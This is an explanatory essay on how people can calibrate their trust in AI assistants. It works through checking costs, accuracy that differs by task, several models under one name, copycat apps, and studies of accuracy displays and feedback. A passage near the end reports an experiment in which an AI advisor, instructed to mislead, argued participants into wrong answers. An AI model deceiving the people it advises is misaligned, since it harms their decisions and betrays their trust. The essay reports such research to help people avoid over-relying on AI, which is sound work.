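Someone who expects better answers from ChatGPT than from an assistant they have never heard of may well be right, but they can still trust ChatGPT too much. Even if ChatGPT is the better of the two, it may be bad at the task at hand or wrong in a particular answer. The person also may not know which model is producing the answers, or even whether the app on their phone comes from OpenAI.

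### From better to right

Suppose a famous assistant answers 85% of a person's questions correctly and an unknown one answers 70%. The person has heard only of the famous one and chooses it, which is a sound choice, but 15% of the answers they read will still be wrong. If they believe every answer because they picked the better assistant, they have mistaken a comparative judgment, that this assistant is more accurate than the other, for a judgment that each answer is right.

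The less accurate assistant will also sometimes be right when the more accurate one is wrong. The table shows how often this happens with yes-or-no questions if the two assistants make their mistakes independently.

| | Unknown assistant right | Unknown assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Famous assistant right | 59.5% | 25.5% |
| Famous assistant wrong | 10.5% | 4.5% |

The two assistants give the same answer to 64% of the questions, and that answer is right 93% of the time. When they disagree, the famous assistant is right 71% of the time, compared with 85% overall, so the person should still side with it, but with less confidence. Real assistants learn from much of the same text and so probably share many mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

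To avoid misplacing their trust, a person needs to know how often the assistant is right, which a ranking of assistants doesn't show. They also need to decide how often it must be right before they will trust it.

### When checking pays

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of checking. Someone who acts without checking can expect to lose (1 − p)L on average. A check that always catches a mistake avoids that loss, so checking pays when

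(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the person asks the famous assistant what year a film came out, to settle a friendly argument. They would pay 50 cents to avoid the embarrassment of being wrong, and they value the minute it would take to look up the film at 20 cents. With a 15% chance that the answer is wrong, the expected loss from not checking is 0.15 × $0.50, or about 8 cents. That is less than 20 cents, so checking isn't worth it.

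Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they need a visa for a trip. If the answer is wrong, they lose $1,200 in flights and hotel bookings. Reading the embassy's website takes 15 minutes, which they value at $10. If the assistant has a 15% chance of being wrong, the expected loss from not checking is 0.15 × $1,200 = $180, so they should check. They should check even if the assistant is right about visas 99% of the time, because the expected loss is still $12.

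In both cases, the person should do the same thing whichever assistant they use. With the unknown assistant, the expected loss on the film question is 15 cents, which is still less than the cost of looking it up, and the visa answer needs checking even more. The difference between 85% and 70% accuracy affects the decision only if checking costs between 15% and 30% of the possible loss. Outside that range, the decision depends on the size of the possible loss, which the assistant's fame doesn't reduce.

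If a real check catches only a share k of mistakes, it is worth doing when k(1 − p)L is greater than c. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure takes almost no effort, but it may catch very few mistakes.

People seem to take the stakes into account. Participants in *CRiDiT* (2026), a study of how trust changes while people use AI, reported being stricter where errors were unacceptable, such as in precise calculations, and more tolerant of gaps in open-ended tasks. But checking can take more effort than people can manage. One participant wanted a risk analysis to be as complete as possible, but said, "I do not have the energy to read everything."

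Most people can roughly estimate L and c. p is harder to estimate because it has to be the chance that the assistant is right about this kind of question, and most people's impressions of the assistant come from other kinds of questions.

### From one task to another

If four fifths of a well-known assistant's questions are in text and the rest are about pictures, it could be right 85% of the time overall by answering 95% of the text questions correctly but only 45% of the picture questions. Someone who has only typed questions would estimate its accuracy at around 95% and would probably expect much the same when they first upload a picture. A lesser-known assistant that is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question would be less accurate overall but much more accurate on pictures.

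The gap in this example is invented, but current models are uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

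Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time. The exam is also harder for AI than an ordinary set of easy questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The more useful finding for a user is that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

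Other visual tests have produced far lower scores. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which contains 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, the best of eight models answered 65.6% correctly within three tries. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems (about 11%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores are out of date. The six models also tended to solve different problems, so a user who knew which model was best overall could not have assumed it was the best for a particular picture.

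People can't reliably predict these weak spots from what they find hard themselves. *FlowBench* (2026) tested judgments about where objects are in a scene. When a question depended on a distance, such as how many objects were near another one, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. On simpler questions, such as which object was closer, people scored 87.2% and GPT-6 Astra 94.2%. The comparison is approximate because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, but GPT-6 Astra's lead was larger on the type of question people found harder.

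Assistants are uneven on text tasks too. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, all seven scored between about 92% and 96%. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge across many fields, they scored between about 12% and 63%. The researchers had turned off web search where they could, so the second range may be lower than what users normally get. Still, someone who saw only the MMLU scores would conclude that all seven were excellent and that the choice among them hardly mattered.

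Users would therefore need accuracy figures for the kind of task they have in mind, measured on the model that answers their questions, rather than a single figure for each assistant.

### From the name to the model

An assistant's name can refer to several systems that differ in accuracy, although it is natural to assume that it refers to only one. A company may give free users one model and paying users another, choose a model automatically for each question, or replace a model without the user noticing. It may also put one name on several products. Microsoft, for example, uses "Copilot" for a chatbot and for features in its office software, and its subsidiary GitHub uses the name for a programming tool.

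One company's models can differ greatly. Kelly and colleagues compared four models each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all widely known companies, and included both leading models and faster, cheaper ones. The 12 models' consistency scores on the easy questions ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

Scherr (2026), in *AI conversation audit*, looked at what free and paying users of ChatGPT get. On March 5, 2026, Scherr used a program to generate 1,320 short conversations with three OpenAI models on 11 health topics, such as diabetes and fitness. Each topic had a neutral question and a version that mentioned something a social media influencer had done, and the program asked each model both versions 20 times each.

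| Model | Who had access | Average length | Reading ease | Tone (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Free users until February 13, 2026 | 227 words | 26.7 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | Free users at the time of the audit | 305 words | 41.8 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Paying users | 423 words | 42.8 | 0.46 |

A higher reading-ease score means simpler text, and a higher tone score means more positive language. The tone figures add Scherr's estimate for each model to the overall average of 0.68. The paid model gave the longest and least positive answers. Its answers were barely easier to read than the newer free model's, but both models' answers were much easier to read than GPT-4o's. American health authorities recommend a reading-ease score of about 60 to 80 for patient materials. Scherr reports that none of the 1,320 answers met this standard, although the highest score in the data,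 70.2, falls inside the range. Mentioning an influencer made answers slightly harder to read.

Scherr also used an automatic classifier to score each answer for six kinds of bias, and the paid model scored above average on all six. This finding is weak. The choice of model explained only about 3% to 4% of the variation in these scores. The six scores also rose and fell almost together, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 between answers on the same topic. Since the classifier barely distinguished even religious bias from repetition, it was probably measuring one thing rather than six. Scherr also warns that its scores don't confirm that an answer is biased.

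The audit shows that two people who both say they "asked ChatGPT" may have read quite different answers. A free user who asked the same question in January and March may also have had answers from two different models. The audit didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether paying users get more correct answers.

Even a published score for the right model may not apply to the assistant. Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets a program send it questions directly. Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to the APIs and, through paid accounts, to the ordinary chat websites. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between two successive versions of the model (4.5 points). The websites were also slightly less consistent when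 the researchers repeated a question.

The gap between API and website scores was sometimes large enough to reverse a ranking. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3% on the website. A website user who picked Sonnet for this kind of task based on the published scores would have gained nothing.

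Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain the gap. Copying the hidden instructions that the websites are thought to add to each conversation didn't close it, and neither did changing the API settings. The companies generally don't disclose exactly which version of a model produces each answer on their websites, so part of the gap may come from different models under the same name. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI products cite when people ask about mental health, had a similar problem. Its researchers used free versions in June and July 2026 and had only a limited ability to record which model each product used. An ordinary user is unlikely to know more about which model produced an answer.

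### From the name to the maker

People who see a familiar name on an app usually assume the app comes from the company that made the name famous. Since ChatGPT became popular, other developers have released apps with similar names and logos, and criminals have used its name on fake download pages to spread malware. The recognition heuristic doesn't protect people from these imitations because it relies only on the name, which the imitators copy.

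Trying the app may not reveal the problem either. A copycat can pass each question to a real OpenAI model and return a good answer, while charging for something that OpenAI offers free or collecting whatever the user types. Trusting the app would then be a mistake even if its answers deserve trust.

The awareness surveys can't show how common this is, because someone who has only ever used a fake ChatGPT app counts as knowing ChatGPT.

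This is the easiest of the four errors to correct, because the user only has to check who published the app or follow a link to it from the company's own website. The checking rule applies with 1 − p as the chance that the app is fake. If one in 100 apps under a famous name were fake and a fake cost its user $200, the expected loss would be $2, so a one-minute check would be worthwhile.

### Accuracy figures and other information

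When people over-trust an assistant because they don't know how accurate it is, telling them can either increase or reduce their reliance on it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which information about a system's accuracy increased people's reliance on it, while expressions of uncertainty reduced reliance. Learning that an assistant is 85% accurate would probably make people trust it more if they had expected 70%, and less if they had never thought about it making mistakes.

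In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested how much an introduction to a system can help people calibrate their trust in it. They showed 418 British adults 15 predictions by an AI that judges whether a mark on the skin is a melanoma. Beforehand, some participants saw examples of high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. Another group also learned that small changes to a photograph, such as blurring or rotating it, could greatly change the prediction. A final group saw no examples.

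The examples made no reliable difference to how closely participants' trust matched the AI's accuracy. Compared with seeing no examples, the information about blurring and rotating affected ratings of individual predictions, but only on some measures. Participants got no better at judging the AI over the 15 cases, perhaps because they never learned the true diagnoses. The study measured trust, and participants did not have to act on the predictions.

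Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction they received. The set of 15 cases a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's accuracy, and the introduction explained about 3%. But the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given identical trust ratings. The set explained about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained about 5%.

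Information about each answer may help users more than a general introduction, because they can then distrust some answers without distrusting them all. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with help from an AI that was often wrong. Some saw a probability beside the AI's answer, and others saw an explanation written by a language model.

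| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |

People who saw the probability recovered from more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes as people who saw the explanation, a gain of 21.3 percentage points, but they also rejected more of its correct answers, a loss of 8.4 points. If the same figures held elsewhere, an AI that was right less than about 72% of the time would lead to more good decisions with the probability shown, and a more accurate one would lead to more with the explanation. For the 85% assistant, showing the probability would lead to slightly fewer good decisions. In the experiment, people solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI, but there was no statistical evidence that any kind of extra information helped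 more than showing the AI's answer by itself.

Showing people the evidence for an answer can lower their trust without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a display that shows the claims in an AI's answer about research papers alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the AI 0.44 standard deviations less with this display than with an ordinary one. How much they relied on the AI did not differ significantly, though an experiment this small could easily miss a difference. Some participants had little time and edited the AI's text very little, whatever they thought of it.

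Showing the name of the model behind each answer might help with automatic switching and silent updates. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes "route receipts", which would show how a system produced an answer, such as whether it searched the web or used a backup model. The proposal is sensible, since an answer from a backup model may deserve less confidence, but the paper does not measure whether receipts change how much people rely on the answers. A model's name is also useful only to people who know how accurate the model is, because others can tell only whether they recognize the name.

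### Feedback on mistakes

Feedback has had the largest effects on reliance, and not all of them are good. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the right answer after each conversation with an AI advisor. An advisor that was always wrong changed their minds in 56% of disagreements on the first question and 35% on the fourth. For an advisor that was always right, the figure rose from 80% to 95%.

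An advisor's good record can make people more likely to accept its mistakes. In the experiment that compared people with and without feedback, the advisor always argued for a wrong answer to the last question, which participants had got right with an average confidence of 95%. Feedback protected people from the advisor that had always been wrong, but it increased the influence of the one that had always been right. With feedback, 67% of people accepted that advisor's false answer, compared with 38% without it.

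Those people had good reason to trust the advisor, since it had never been wrong before. But learning which advisor was reliable did not help them judge the one answer in front of them. The same pattern appeared when the advisor gave only a one-line hint. With feedback, 25% of people followed a wrong hint from a source that had always been right, compared with 6% for a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

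Another common suggestion is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments had already given an answer and rated their confidence in it, and many still switched to a wrong one.

Feedback describes past answers, so it can't easily protect people from an unknown model or a new kind of task. Participants who recognized that their advisor was often wrong also couldn't tell why. Someone had told the advisor to mislead them, but they thought it was about as likely that the advisor was making honest mistakes.

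Most assistants don't tell users when they were wrong, but people can test an assistant by asking it questions they already know the answers to, on the subject they need help with. If it gets 17 out of 20 right, its true accuracy on that subject could still plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. A test that short can expose a very bad assistant, but it can't reliably distinguish one that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time.
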